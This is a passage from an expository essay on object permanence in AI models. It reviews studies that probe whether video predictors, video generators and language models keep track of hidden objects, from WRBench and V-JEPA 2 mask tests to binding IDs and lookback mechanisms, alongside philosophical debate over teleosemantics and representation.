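| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |
| WanX2.1 Turbo | 1.0% | 0.651 | 0.777 |

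Lu and colleagues conclude that current generators tend to resume the target in the state it was in when the camera left it. They also find that bringing the target back is a different ability from showing what has happened to it. Gen3C builds a three-dimensional record of the scene from an existing video, which helps it bring the target back in most clips. Hailuo has no such record and mostly keeps the target on the screen, yet the two have almost the same state scores on return. HyDRA has a memory designed for things that reappear, but its state score on return is the lowest of the 23 generators. WanX2.1 Turbo has the highest, but that score means very little because it is based on 1% of its clips.

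The state score on return also depended on the kind of event. Each of the 25 families of scenes comes in four versions, depending on whether the target moves and whether it changes in some other way, such as by folding or tipping over. These other changes lowered the score by an average of 0.068, while movement raised it by 0.038. Gen3C scored 0.711 for targets that moved and 0.559 for targets that changed in place. A stored record of surfaces cannot contain a change that happened off camera, so a generator that relies on one has to restore the old appearance or invent a new one. Lu and colleagues say that generators need a "what-memory" to record hidden changes, in addition to their existing "where-memory". The weaker results for these changes are probably the study's best support for the sceptical view, because they suggest that some generators store views of a scene without updating what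 is in it.

Larger models did not score higher. Wan-Fun 2.1 scored 0.66 in its version with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.62 in its version with 14 billion. In a newer pair from the same family, the drop from the small model to the large one was smaller, from 0.664 to 0.649. But the large version of Wan-Fun 2.1 also brought the target back more often, so the two versions' scores are averages over different sets of clips. The large version's average may include harder cases in which the small one never brought the target back, so the comparison is too weak to show that size does harm.

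Lu and colleagues checked the automatic scores against 2,547 human verdicts. Annotators saw two clips at a time and said which was better on one measure. For state on return, the annotators agreed closely with one another, and the automatic scores disagreed with their choice in only 8 of 136 pairs. The rank correlation between the human and automatic comparisons was 0.66, compared with 0.48 for state in view. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which of two clips handles the return better, but these comparisons don't show how good a clip with a score of 0.62 is.

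Even a perfect measure would leave open how the failures relate to object permanence. WRBench sets a higher standard than permanence, because a hidden object must also go on changing. If a cat is still on the floor when the camera returns, one explanation is that the generator treated it as still existing in a particular place but was wrong about what the cat did while hidden. A sceptic can reply that the generator only copied its last view of the cat. The output is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

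Another problem with blaming the hidden interval is that 14 of the 23 generators had a higher state score on return than in view. The two scores come from different clips and partly different questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many generators have trouble producing the event even in view. If a generator often fails to make the cat jump in full view, we can infer little about what it represents from the cat's failure to jump unseen. Across the generators, the scores in view had correlations of 0.60 to 0.79 with those on return, which is not especially weak, although Lu and colleagues describe them as weak predictors.

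Some tests are closer to ordinary object permanence. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested 14 video models on WROP, a set of 300 questions from 150 programs that generate scenes. For each question, the model is given the first half of an event and has to generate the rest. When three balls rolled into a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth ball at the exit. In another scene, a ball was under one of three cups on a turntable. Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly but then lifted the cup that had come round to the front instead of the one with the ball.

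In these errors, the models seem to follow positions in the picture instead of objects, but they had different tasks. Gemini Omni Flash edits an existing clip frame by frame, and Zhang and colleagues point out that models of this kind cannot show events that happen after the clip ends. The main results are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, based on 361 blind comparisons by 20 people. The raters also considered natural motion and agreement with the prompt, so the ratings do not measure permanence alone.

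Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on 1.5 million clips from the same 150 programs. It was rated 1680, compared with 1457 for the next best model that directly continues a clip. They warn that the gap may partly reflect differences in design. The exam did not include the same model before this training, and its questions came from the programs that produced the training clips. So the result doesn't show how much the training would improve the model's performance on unfamiliar scenes.

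Neither study examined the generators' internal activity. A generator has to turn that activity into pictures, and it can lose information in the process. The activity might include the cat's new position while the part that draws the final frames relies more on the last view of the cat. V-JEPA 2 similarly lost information about the ball between its encoder and its predictor. Experiments on generators' internal activity are needed to find out whether they contain more than they render.

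However, a state that never affected a generator's output would not count as a representation in the strict sense, so defenders of this reply need to find some output that the hidden state affects. If they find one, failures like the misplaced cat would show that the generator uses its representation unreliably. Otherwise, "the model has the information" would mean only that a probe can extract it.

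### About the ball or about the patches

Even if a network has a state that stays active while a ball is behind a screen and affects what the network predicts, that state could be about either the ball or the patches that will appear at the edge of the screen. Ordinary videos don't distinguish these possibilities, because the patches appear when the ball comes out. They would differ if someone behind the screen swapped the ball for an identical one and rolled that out. The expected patches would appear on time, so a state about patches would be correct, but a state about the original ball coming out would be mistaken.

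Some philosophers settle such questions by asking what a state is for. This approach, teleosemantics, belongs to a group of theories that aim to explain how mental states can be about things, usually in purely physical terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, gives the example of monkeys with different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees when they hear the leopard call. The call means that there is a leopard because that is when running into a tree helps them survive. A signal's meaning depends on the animals that respond to it and on when their response serves its purpose.

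In the video network, the part that responds to the state computes the prediction, and training rewards it for matching the codes or pixels that come next. It succeeds whenever the right patches appear, including after the swap and even in a cartoon, where there is no ball. On this account, one could easily conclude that the state is about patches.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, raises a related challenge for language models. Researchers often appeal to teleosemantics when they say that these models represent the world. But the theory requires a suitable history of selection, which the paper argues current models have serious difficulty meeting. It concludes that the internal activity of a model trained only to predict text represents statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns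 such a model into a useful assistant, redirects its representations towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of answers.

One example is the sentence about the woman who puts a ball in a box and carries the box to the kitchen. On this view, the model's state before fine-tuning would be about the words that tend to follow such sentences. After fine-tuning, it would be about what people believe is in the box. It would not be about the ball in either case. The paper argues that a system without states directed at the world can still be competent in matters concerning the world, at least where understanding is concerned.

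The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein defend the opposite view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They list selection as one of five conditions that different theories place on representation, and they argue that training satisfies it. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to improve its predictions, and changes that help tend to stay. A state can therefore exist because of what it does, as a heart or an alarm call can. Evolution works on random variation, while training calculates which adjustments will reduce the error, but it is hard to see why that difference should prevent a state from acquiring a function.

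This answers the complaint that networks have no history of selection, but it does not settle what that history selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that predicting text puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. For them, the question is whether a model comes to represent the world as a means of predicting text.

The reply is persuasive because something can get its function from being a means to an end. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so has helped animals survive and reproduce, even though natural selection doesn't reward pumping blood for its own sake. In the same way, a state in the network could have the function of indicating where the ball is if that is how it reduced prediction errors during training. When the ball was swapped, the state would then have failed to perform its function even though the network still predicted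 the patches correctly.

Whether the state is about the ball therefore depends on the mechanism. If the network carried forward an estimate of the ball's position while the ball was hidden, the ball's lasting existence helps explain why the predictions were good. If the network learned only that a red patch at one edge of a screen precedes a red patch at the other, the patches are enough to explain its success. Experiments can help distinguish these mechanisms, but a theory based on history has to consider the mechanism that worked during training, not just the one researchers find in an unusual test. Experiments may also fail to settle the question, because balls and patches move together in most training videos.

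For language models, some philosophers put more weight on fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that at least some of these models have internal states whose meaning doesn't depend on a human interpreter. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses how fine-tuning might support this claim. If training makes a model more likely to produce statements that people have labelled as true, it makes the model's output fit the world better, which may give the model's internal states functions that involve the world.

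Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, replies that such a history is connected to the world only through the people who do the rating. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals whose ancestors had to find food and escape predators. Language models are instead selected for producing adequate language, and Cojocariu thinks the theory loses its explanatory power when applied to them.

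This objection does not apply directly to video models. V-JEPA compares its predictions with codes computed from recordings, without human raters. But the comparison still depends only on what the camera recorded, so the network may be following patches of the image instead of objects. This worry would be easier to answer for a network that learned by controlling a robot, if its connections changed when the robot dropped a ball or reached into an empty box. The success of the robot's actions would depend on the object itself, since a robot cannot grasp a patch.

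Other philosophers doubt that networks represent anything, whether objects or appearances. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, argue that researchers read representations into deep learning because of a philosophical picture of the mind, not because the technology requires it. An engineer can reuse a network's internal code for an image in another task, but in their view this makes the code a representation only for the engineer. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise describes language models as anti-representationalist, because they can access facts only through people who could freely alter the training data.

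Beckmann and colleagues are right that a state's usefulness to an engineer proves little about what the network represents. But they mainly argue against the idea that networks contain symbols that correspond one to one with things in the world. A state can represent a ball in the strict sense without being such a symbol, and researchers can test whether the network itself uses the state by intervening on it.

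## What video models keep of an object once it is hidden

Benchmark scores for whole clips don't show whether a network contains information about a hidden ball, or whether that information affects its predictions. Xie and Alanwar built a test for V-JEPA 2 that examines only the hidden part of the picture, in steps of about a quarter of a second.

### Paired scenes and the nearest world

The videos come in pairs. Both show a ball rolling along a row at constant speed over a textured background, and in some scenes rectangles drift above it. At a chosen frame, the ball vanishes in one video and keeps rolling in the other. The two videos are identical up to that frame, and afterwards they differ only inside the band along which the ball would travel. In another version, the ball stops four frames before the chosen frame, so a network could place it correctly without working out any movement.

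V-JEPA 2 never receives the band after the chosen frame, so its predictor has to fill in the band's codes from the rest of a window of about four seconds. Xie and Alanwar use the encoder and the predictor exactly as Meta released them. They run the encoder on the two complete videos to get reference codes for the band with and without a ball. If the prediction is closer to the codes with the ball, the scene counts as "present". Four ball sizes, three numbers of rectangles and five random variants make 60 scenes, and the main result is the share that count as present at each step.

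This share depends only on which reference is nearer. To measure by how much, Xie and Alanwar also compute a signed distance:

*e* = (‖*ẑ* − *z*_absent‖₁ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*_present‖₁) / ‖*z*_present − *z*_absent‖₁

Here *ẑ* is the prediction, and the other two symbols are the reference codes. Suppose the references are 10 units apart and the prediction is 12.0 units from the empty band and 11.6 from the band with the ball. Then *e* is 0.4/10 = 0.04, and the scene counts as present. If the distances were 11.7 and 12.0, *e* would be −0.03 and the scene would count as absent. Both distances are longer than the gap between the references because the prediction also gets other things slightly wrong, such as the background texture. Those errors add about equally to both distances, so *e* tends to be close to zero even when the prediction clearly matches one world better.

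The results need controls because a predictor might lean towards one answer regardless of its input. One control uses the same mask in a scene that never contained a ball. In another, as in the control for the box, a ball on the same row leaves the picture at the instant the mask begins. The last comparison replaces the prediction with the encoder's codes from the last visible moment, which gives the score of a system that only repeats what it last received.

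### A moving ball and a still one

Xie and Alanwar tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2. The table gives the percentage of scenes that counted as present for ViT-H, the middle size, which did best on IntPhys under their scoring.

| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Same mask, no ball ever drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
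| Copy of the last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| Still ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Same mask, no ball ever drawn | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Copy of the last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

The moving ball disappeared from the prediction after a single step. The still ball counted as present in an average of 41% of scenes from 0.53 seconds on, while the control never exceeded 7%. A copy of the last view scored 98% over the same period, so the predictor did worse on the still ball than if it had changed nothing. The smallest and largest versions also lost the moving ball almost at once, and they kept the still one in only 16% and 13% of scenes, respectively.

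To check whether the predictor had kept the moving ball but misjudged its speed, Xie and Alanwar added a reference world in which the ball had stopped where it was last visible. From 0.8 seconds on, the prediction was nearest to the empty world in 60% to 97% of decisions.

Xie and Alanwar also let the band reappear in the last four frames with the ball in it, so the input showed the ball both before and after the gap. A person could easily fill in the middle, but the network's prediction hardly changed, except at the last hidden step, where the share rose from 0% to 15%. They hypothesize that the predictor fills in a hidden region mainly from its immediate neighbours. V-JEPA's training masks hide the same block in every frame, so the network can often predict the block's contents from what surrounds it in the same frame, without using the past. Some of their own training results don't fit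 this hypothesis well.

Predictors of this family are good at using what surrounds a masked area to fill it in. *The JEPA Predictor* (2026) tested I-JEPA, a relative of V-JEPA for still pictures. When I-JEPA's predictor filled in the missing codes, a classifier still recognised about 98% of pictures with large masks covering 56% to 77% of the image. But the predictor can use the visible parts of a partly masked object, while for a ball completely hidden behind a mask it has only the earlier frames that showed the ball.

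The test may also be unfair to the network, because training hides about 90% of each clip while this test leaves most of the picture visible. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a test closer to training, hiding a block ahead of the ball in every frame and a random 90% of the remaining context. ViT-H then kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds in 87% to 100% of scenes, while the control fell to 2% after the first step. The other two versions of the network still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

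The same ViT-H network can continue a moving ball's path for about a second when it has little else to base a prediction on. When a full picture surrounds the gap, it fills the gap with background instead. So it failed the main test partly because it didn't use the past, although it is able to. But even in the favourable version, the share dropped to 27% at the next step.

### The trace that remains

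Some of these decisions were closer than the shares in the table suggest. For the moving ball, *e* fell from +0.014 at 0 seconds to −0.030 at 0.27 seconds, and this small change took the share from 92% to 0%. In scenes that never had a ball, *e* was −0.094. The prediction for the hidden ball had moved to the "absent" side, but it still differed measurably from the prediction for those scenes, and the difference lasted to the end of the window.

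To measure how much of the ball was left in the prediction, Xie and Alanwar projected it onto the line between the two references, so that 0 stands for the empty band and 1 for the band with the ball. This measure ignores errors in other directions. After 0.53 seconds the prediction was at 0.43, the control at 0.14 and the copy of the last view at 0.87. Measured from the control, the prediction had kept 0.29/0.73, or about 40%, of what a copy would have kept. The prediction was still at 0.33 after 2.93 seconds. When the ball had left the picture instead of going behind the mask, the value stayed between 0.15 and 0.19, so the trace reflects a ball in this place and not just that a ball was in the scene earlier.

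The meaning of such a trace is somewhat uncertain. V-JEPA 2 learns by minimising absolute differences, and under that rule the best guess for a number that is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest is 0. A network that assigned a 40% probability to the ball being there could therefore still make an empty prediction. Xie and Alanwar suggest testing their measures on a predictor whose correct probabilities are known, but they have not yet done so. They put more weight on the decision than on the trace because the decision is what another program would get from the predictor's output.

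### The contents of a closed box

In the closing-box test, the box that hides the ball remains in view, staying still in some scenes and moving in others. The encoder passes this test. Using its codes, probes detected with 100% accuracy whether a ball was visible, even for the smallest balls. When the closed box had moved, they detected with 91% to 100% accuracy whether a ball was inside, throughout the 3.5 seconds after the box closed.

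After 0.53 seconds, the predictor's codes for the opening box were closer to the world with the ball in only 5% of scenes. The share fell to 2% after 1.07 seconds and to zero at longer delays. For a box that stayed where it was, the share was only a little higher, at most 17%. These figures come from the nearest-world rule, while the encoder's come from trained probes, so the gap between encoder and predictor might have been due to the method. Xie and Alanwar therefore applied a probe trained on the encoder's codes, unchanged, to the predictor's output. It detected the ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none at the longer delays.

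The encoder's success only partly resembles memory, because the encoder processes all the visible frames of a window together, and its codes for the closed box can draw directly on the frames in which the ball went in. Its success seems to depend on the container. When Xie and Alanwar added a drawn coin to films of real hands, a probe detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56% to 59% once the hand had closed.

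The predictor's output also still contains some information about the ball. A new probe, trained on that output, could distinguish scenes with a ball in the box from the controls with at least 99% accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example of how an output can contain the right answer and still be wrong. A model scores two answers and picks the one with the higher score. It always gives the first answer 0, and gives the second −1 when that answer is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model therefore picks the first answer every time, even though the second score shows which answer is right.

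Similarly, V-JEPA 2's output differs depending on whether the ball went into the box, but it does not contain the pattern that the encoder produces for a ball. The encoder's information about the closed box barely meets the strict definition of a representation, because it has so little effect on the prediction. After 0.53 seconds, *e* was only 0.008 higher for a box with a ball inside than for a box that had never held one.

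Much simpler networks can also contain information they don't use. *The Objective Decides* (2026) studied networks that learn to predict physical systems in which some quantity stays constant. Probes could read that quantity almost perfectly from a network that made no use of it. When the training target rewarded keeping the quantity constant, the direction in the network's activity that the probes read came to affect its predictions. The right training might therefore get V-JEPA 2's predictor to use what the encoder already provides.

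### Cosmos and the box that moves

Because Cosmos predicts each token only from earlier ones, Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it gave to two continuations at the moment the box opened, one with the ball inside and one with the box empty. They took the difference between the two log probabilities, then subtracted the same difference for the control in which a ball leaves the picture as the box closes. A positive result means that the model gives a ball in the box more probability because the ball went there.

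When the box stayed put, the result was +20.7 after 1.07 seconds and +18.7 after 2.13 seconds, and it was positive in 97% and 87% of the 30 scenes, respectively. When the box moved, the results were −2.7 and −10.3. Cosmos therefore seems to keep a ball where it disappeared, but not to move it along with its container. The test it passes is closer to the 1985 infant experiment, in which the yellow box also stayed where it was.

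The result for the moving box depended on the control. It scored +20.1 after 1.07 seconds when compared with a box that had never held a ball, but a ball that had left the picture had much the same effect. The score therefore shows only that Cosmos predicted a ball would appear somewhere, not that it kept track of the ball in the box. Xie and Alanwar can't explain why the other results for the moving box are negative instead of zero. They also ran Cosmos below the resolution it was trained on, using their own version of its code, so the contrast between the two boxes is more reliable than the exact values.

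VideoMAE kept almost nothing of a hidden object. Its large version still drew the largest ball 0.3 seconds after it was hidden, but stopped drawing the smaller ones sooner or never drew them.

### What training adds

If the encoder already has the information needed to track a hidden object, the predictor might learn to use it quickly. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on computer-drawn scenes in which a ball enters a box, misses it, leaves the picture or never appears. The predictor then predicted the ball in the box in 100% of scenes at every delay up to 2.93 seconds, whether or not the box moved. It did not predict a ball in a box that had never held one, or in a box that closed as a ball left the picture. The perfect score is not very surprising, since the same program drew the training and test scenes. But the predictor still scored 85% to 97% with natural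 video behind the box.

The training also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether this was because the network had learned object permanence and was applying it to the benchmark, Xie and Alanwar trained further copies on scenes from the same program, but without hiding the insides of boxes. In one set the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random position in every frame, so that no object lasted. The table compares the results. Its two IntPhys columns use different scoring rules. One uses two frames of context throughout, and the other uses Garrido and colleagues' rule, which takes the lowest surprise over several context lengths.

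| Extra training scenes | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Hidden moving ball present after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Objects move | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

Training on scenes without lasting objects also improved the benchmark score. With two context frames, it accounts for 4.5 of the 10.1 points gained from normal movement, so nearly half the gain may come from getting used to computer-drawn scenes. Training on scenes where nothing moved almost matched normal movement on that rule, although it left the predictor poor at following a hidden moving ball. None of the three kinds of training made the predictor reliable at keeping track of a ball in a closed box. A better IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a network has become better at keeping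 track of hidden objects. The box training brought no gain on the harder IntPhys 2.

The same comparison raises a problem for Xie and Alanwar's test. The predictor trained on randomly jumping objects also kept a still ball behind the mask in 88% to 100% of scenes. It can't have learned this from lasting objects, although the background in its training scenes did last. Xie and Alanwar accept that, on these scenes, their test cannot distinguish a trained network that has learned that objects persist from one that has only become used to the drawing style and copies its last view. The result for the closed box is less open to this doubt, because copying the codes of a closed box does not produce a ball.

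Training on boxes also made the predictor's expectation hard to change. In one version of the mask test, the band reappears for the last four frames, this time empty. The predictor trained on boxes still put the ball in the band in 65% to 100% of scenes until 1.6 seconds after it was hidden. This is partly defensible, because an empty band at the end shows that the ball has gone but not when it left. A different predictor, trained on natural video with masks that start partway through a clip, did change its answer. After 0.8 seconds, it put the ball in the band in 63% of scenes when the band stayed hidden but in only 5% when the band reappeared empty. Xie and Alanwar call the expectation produced by box training a prior, and its resistance to evidence matters for whether it could count as a belief.

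Their work with real hands shows how easily training can teach a model the wrong rule. They trained a predictor on clips in which a hand either closed over a coin or had never held one. It predicted a coin in 75% of cases when the coin was in the hand, and in every case when the coin had been removed before the hand closed. It had apparently learned that a hand that has held a coin will show a coin. When they added clips of removed coins and also trained the encoder, the network got all three situations right on eight new hand closures, three of which had a version with the coin removed. But its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

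Further training on natural video, with the original kind of mask, also taught the smallest version to follow a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but not to keep a still one. When some of the masks started partway through the video, the network instead kept the moving ball where it was last visible. Learning to predict codes evidently doesn't prevent a network from keeping hidden objects, but Xie and Alanwar haven't established which part of the training determines whether it does.

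Giving the predictor the missing evidence directly has had a smaller effect. *HERA* (2026) added a module to V-JEPA 2 that stores codes from earlier in the clip and passes them to the otherwise unchanged predictor. Its largest version's score on the main set of IntPhys 2 rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, which is still close to guessing.

All of Xie and Alanwar's measurements over time come from scenes made with one drawing program, with rigid boxes and a ball that moves along one row at one speed. The main results cover a single family of models and exclude its newer version, V-JEPA 2.1. There is no comparable test on film of real objects going out of sight, and the work is a preprint. The failure to use the encoder's information about boxes is well documented for these models in these scenes, but it is too early to extend the finding to video models in general, especially those that generate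 video.

### Whether video generators know more than they show

WRBench and similar benchmarks score a generator on its finished videos, usually with another model as the judge. *World Observer* (2026) argues that such a judge rates whether an object's return looks natural and can't verify where the object went while out of view. Researchers can avoid the judge by examining the generator's internal activity, and several groups have found more information there than the videos suggest.

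Most of these generators use diffusion. An autoencoder first compresses the video into a smaller set of numbers called a latent. The generator starts from a latent of pure noise and removes the noise in many steps, using a transformer to compute each step. To probe a generator, researchers need clips that they know to be possible or impossible, but a generator doesn't normally start from a given clip. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, therefore ran the process backwards, from the latent of an existing clip to noise in 100 steps, and recorded the transformer's activity along the way.

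Esmati and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify single clips as possible or impossible. Averaged over IntPhys and another benchmark, InfLevel, the probes were right for 81.27% of clips with the smallest version of the generator Wan, and for 71.36% with the smallest version of V-JEPA 2. They were right only half the time with the autoencoder's latents, which the transformer had not yet processed. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer itself constructs the information, although nobody trained it to judge physics.

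Esmati and colleagues also tested which parts of the transformer matter. They added noise to one block of layers at a time while the generator produced a video, then ran the video back through the model and used the probe to rate it. In Wan, noise did the most damage in the early blocks, particularly the fourth to the sixth, although the probes had read the information best around block 22 of 30. But noise in an early block also disturbs every block after it, and the damage is measured with the same probe whose meaning is in question. Esmati and colleagues call their evidence largely correlational.

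The word "show" in the title could also mislead, because the probes judged clips from benchmarks rather than the generator's own videos. Esmati and colleagues rely on other studies for the claim that these generators break physical laws. A model could recognise that a ball has vanished from a benchmark clip and still be unable to produce a correct clip itself. Each clip also gets only a single label, so the probes don't establish that anything in the network represents the ball while it is behind the screen.

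Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, used a related signal to select videos during generation. They had a generator start several videos at once, and a small network trained on the generator's middle layers dropped the less plausible ones early. For one generator, this did as well as finishing four videos and picking the best, and took 37% less time. Engineers can therefore use the information, but the result does not show that the generator itself uses it.

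Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, came closer to showing that a model uses the information it encodes. They gave three video generators noisy versions of simulated scenes and found that probes could read quantities such as the speed of a ball and the strength of gravity from the generators' internal activity. The information was concentrated in the 1% to 2% of codes around the object. Adding the probe's direction for rolling to that activity could make the generated ball roll the other way. This changed the video itself, which Alam's steering of VideoMAE did not do. However, the ball was in view, so the experiment did not test hidden objects.

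### Tuning the readouts alike

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for hidden knowledge of this sort and mostly failed to find it. The study tested two versions of MDM and one of MotionDiffuse, which turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into the movements of a human skeleton. These models suit this purpose better than video generators because at every step they estimate the finished movement, from which one can calculate exactly whether the body is balanced, in the air or falling at the right speed.

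The model computes this estimate from its internal activity and the noisy input. If *y* is a fact about the finished movement, *x̂* the estimate, *a* the activity and *x* the noisy input, then for MDM

*I*(*y*; *x̂*) ≤ *I*(*y*; *a*, *x*)

where *I* measures how much information one thing carries about another. The activity and input together always contain at least as much about *y* as the estimate does, so in that sense every such model "knows" at least as much as it shows. The interesting case is one in which the activity contains something that a good reading of the estimate can't recover.

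Ghorbani first made the usual comparison, using the activity and the estimate from a fifth of the way through the process. In one version of MDM, a linear probe on the activity explained 85% of the variation in the balance of the finished movements, while the balance calculated from the estimate explained 78%. This gap doesn't show that the activity held hidden knowledge, because the probe had been trained and the calculation had not. When Ghorbani trained and tuned flexible readouts for both in the same way, the estimate reached 89% and the activity 86%, and a readout given both did no better than one given the estimate alone. The results were similar for whether the body was in flight, and for MotionDiffuse.

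Ghorbani tested whether the method was too weak to find anything by adding an artificial signal to the activity. For balance, the method detected a signal worth only half a percentage point. It also found one exception to the null result. Early in the process, MDM's activity contained information about how fast a jumping body would fall that could not yet be read from the estimate. In one version, adding the activity raised the explained variation from 35% to 43%, but this gain had shrunk to under two points by 60% of the way through.

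Ghorbani also rechecked the claim that the autoencoder's latents contain no information about whether a clip is possible. Simple linear probes did no better than guessing, partly because Esmati and colleagues' method, as Ghorbani reconstructed it, averages the latent over the whole clip. Reordering the frames doesn't change this average, so much of what happens when a ball vanishes is lost. Ghorbani instead measured the size of the change from frame to frame in each part of a coarse grid. A linear readout of these changes and the original grid values picked out the possible clip in 79.6% of IntPhys pairs. The latents therefore did contain the information, but in a form that a linear probe can't use.

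This makes a failed linear probe weaker evidence that information is missing, but it doesn't show that the transformer contributes nothing. When Ghorbani's readout was given clips one at a time, it was right for only 62% of them, while Esmati and colleagues report an average of 81% for Wan over two benchmarks. The transformer probably does put the information into a more usable form. Ghorbani did not probe a video transformer, and the models in the main study generate skeletons without any objects to hide, so the close match between activity and estimate may not carry over to video. Claims about video models still need a fair comparison, which Esmati and colleagues' evidence does not provide.

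Xie and Alanwar's result for the closed box partly meets it, since they applied the same probe to the encoder's codes and to the predictor's output. But their newly trained probe could also detect from the output whether the ball had gone in. The box results therefore show that the predictor fails to express the ball in the form the encoder uses, not that it destroys the information. How much this failure matters depends on how the output is used. A researcher can train another probe, but a planner that compares predicted codes with the encoder's codes for a desired outcome would treat the box as empty.

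## Whether language models follow the same thing through change

Text can pose the closed-box problem with a description such as "The apple is in Box A, the key is in Box B. The apple is moved to Box B." Someone who follows this understands that the apple now in Box B is the same one that was in Box A. A language model could do the same by keeping a record of the apple and updating its location when it reads the second sentence. It could also keep no such record and search the text when asked a question. In that case, no state inside the model would place the apple in Box B until somebody asked.

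The design of these models makes it hard to update a record. A transformer that predicts text computes a series of codes for each token, one per layer, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. The second sentence therefore cannot change the codes for "apple" and "Box A" in the first. A model can record the move only in the codes of a later token, and the old codes remain available.

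### Labels that pair objects with boxes

Even before anything moves, the model has to keep apart which object is in which box. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, explain this with binding IDs, abstract labels that the model adds to the codes of things that belong together. The codes for "apple" and "Box A" would share one label, and those for "key" and "Box B" another. To find out what is in Box B, the model looks for the object with the same label as Box B. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the label is simply added to the content:

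code(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

Here *f*(*a*) is a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for the object *a*, and *b*(*k*) is a vector that stands for the label of the *k*-th pair. The codes for the boxes have the same form but use their own label vectors.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. In their texts, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name the city where one of them lives. They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the labels of the two countries without changing the rest of each code. The model then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the labels of the two people, the changes cancelled out and accuracy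 returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size made almost no difference.

Labels taken from one text even work in an unrelated one. With three pairs in a text, labels taken from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals, compared with 88% for labels taken from the capitals themselves and a third for guessing. A binding ID resembles an object file in that it holds facts together without describing any of them. Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

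But a binding ID marks a pairing, while an object file stays with the apple when it leaves Box A. If the apple's label pairs it with Box A, then when the apple moves, either the label has to change or something else has to redirect the model's search. These experiments can't show which happens, because nothing in the texts moves.

### How the model finds the matching label

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied the search itself. The beliefs in the title belong to characters in stories, and they did not examine whether the model has beliefs of its own. (Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text, but explain that this is shorthand for answering in line with it.) In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what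 Carla believes her container holds. If the question is about something she could not have seen, the right answer is "unknown".

On their account, the model labels each character, container and drink by its order, such as "second character" or "first drink". It then uses two copies of a label in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. One copy, the address, is part of an earlier token's code, next to content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model has to answer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the content forward. The question about Carla takes two lookbacks. In the first, her label and her container's label lead to the label "second drink", and in the second, that label leads to the word "coffee". In the same way, before the apple moves, Box B's label would lead to "second object" and then to "key".

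To test this, they used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and copied the activity at the last token, a colon, from another story into the original one. The answer to the original story was coffee, its second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its answer was tea, its first drink. If the copied activity contained the answer itself, the model should answer "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions. Activity from layers after the 56th produced "tea" in all 80 cases, while activity from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Exchanging the addresses and their contents at the drink words, in layers 33 to 38, also changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

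This is strong evidence for pointers, since it is hard to see why else the model would give an answer that fits neither question. It also suggests how a model could recognise the same individual later in a text. When Carla's name comes up in the question, the model retrieves the label she received at her first mention. A label like "first object" could similarly stay with the apple wherever it went, as long as every later mention of the apple led back to that label. In these stories, however, the repeated name is enough to link the mentions.

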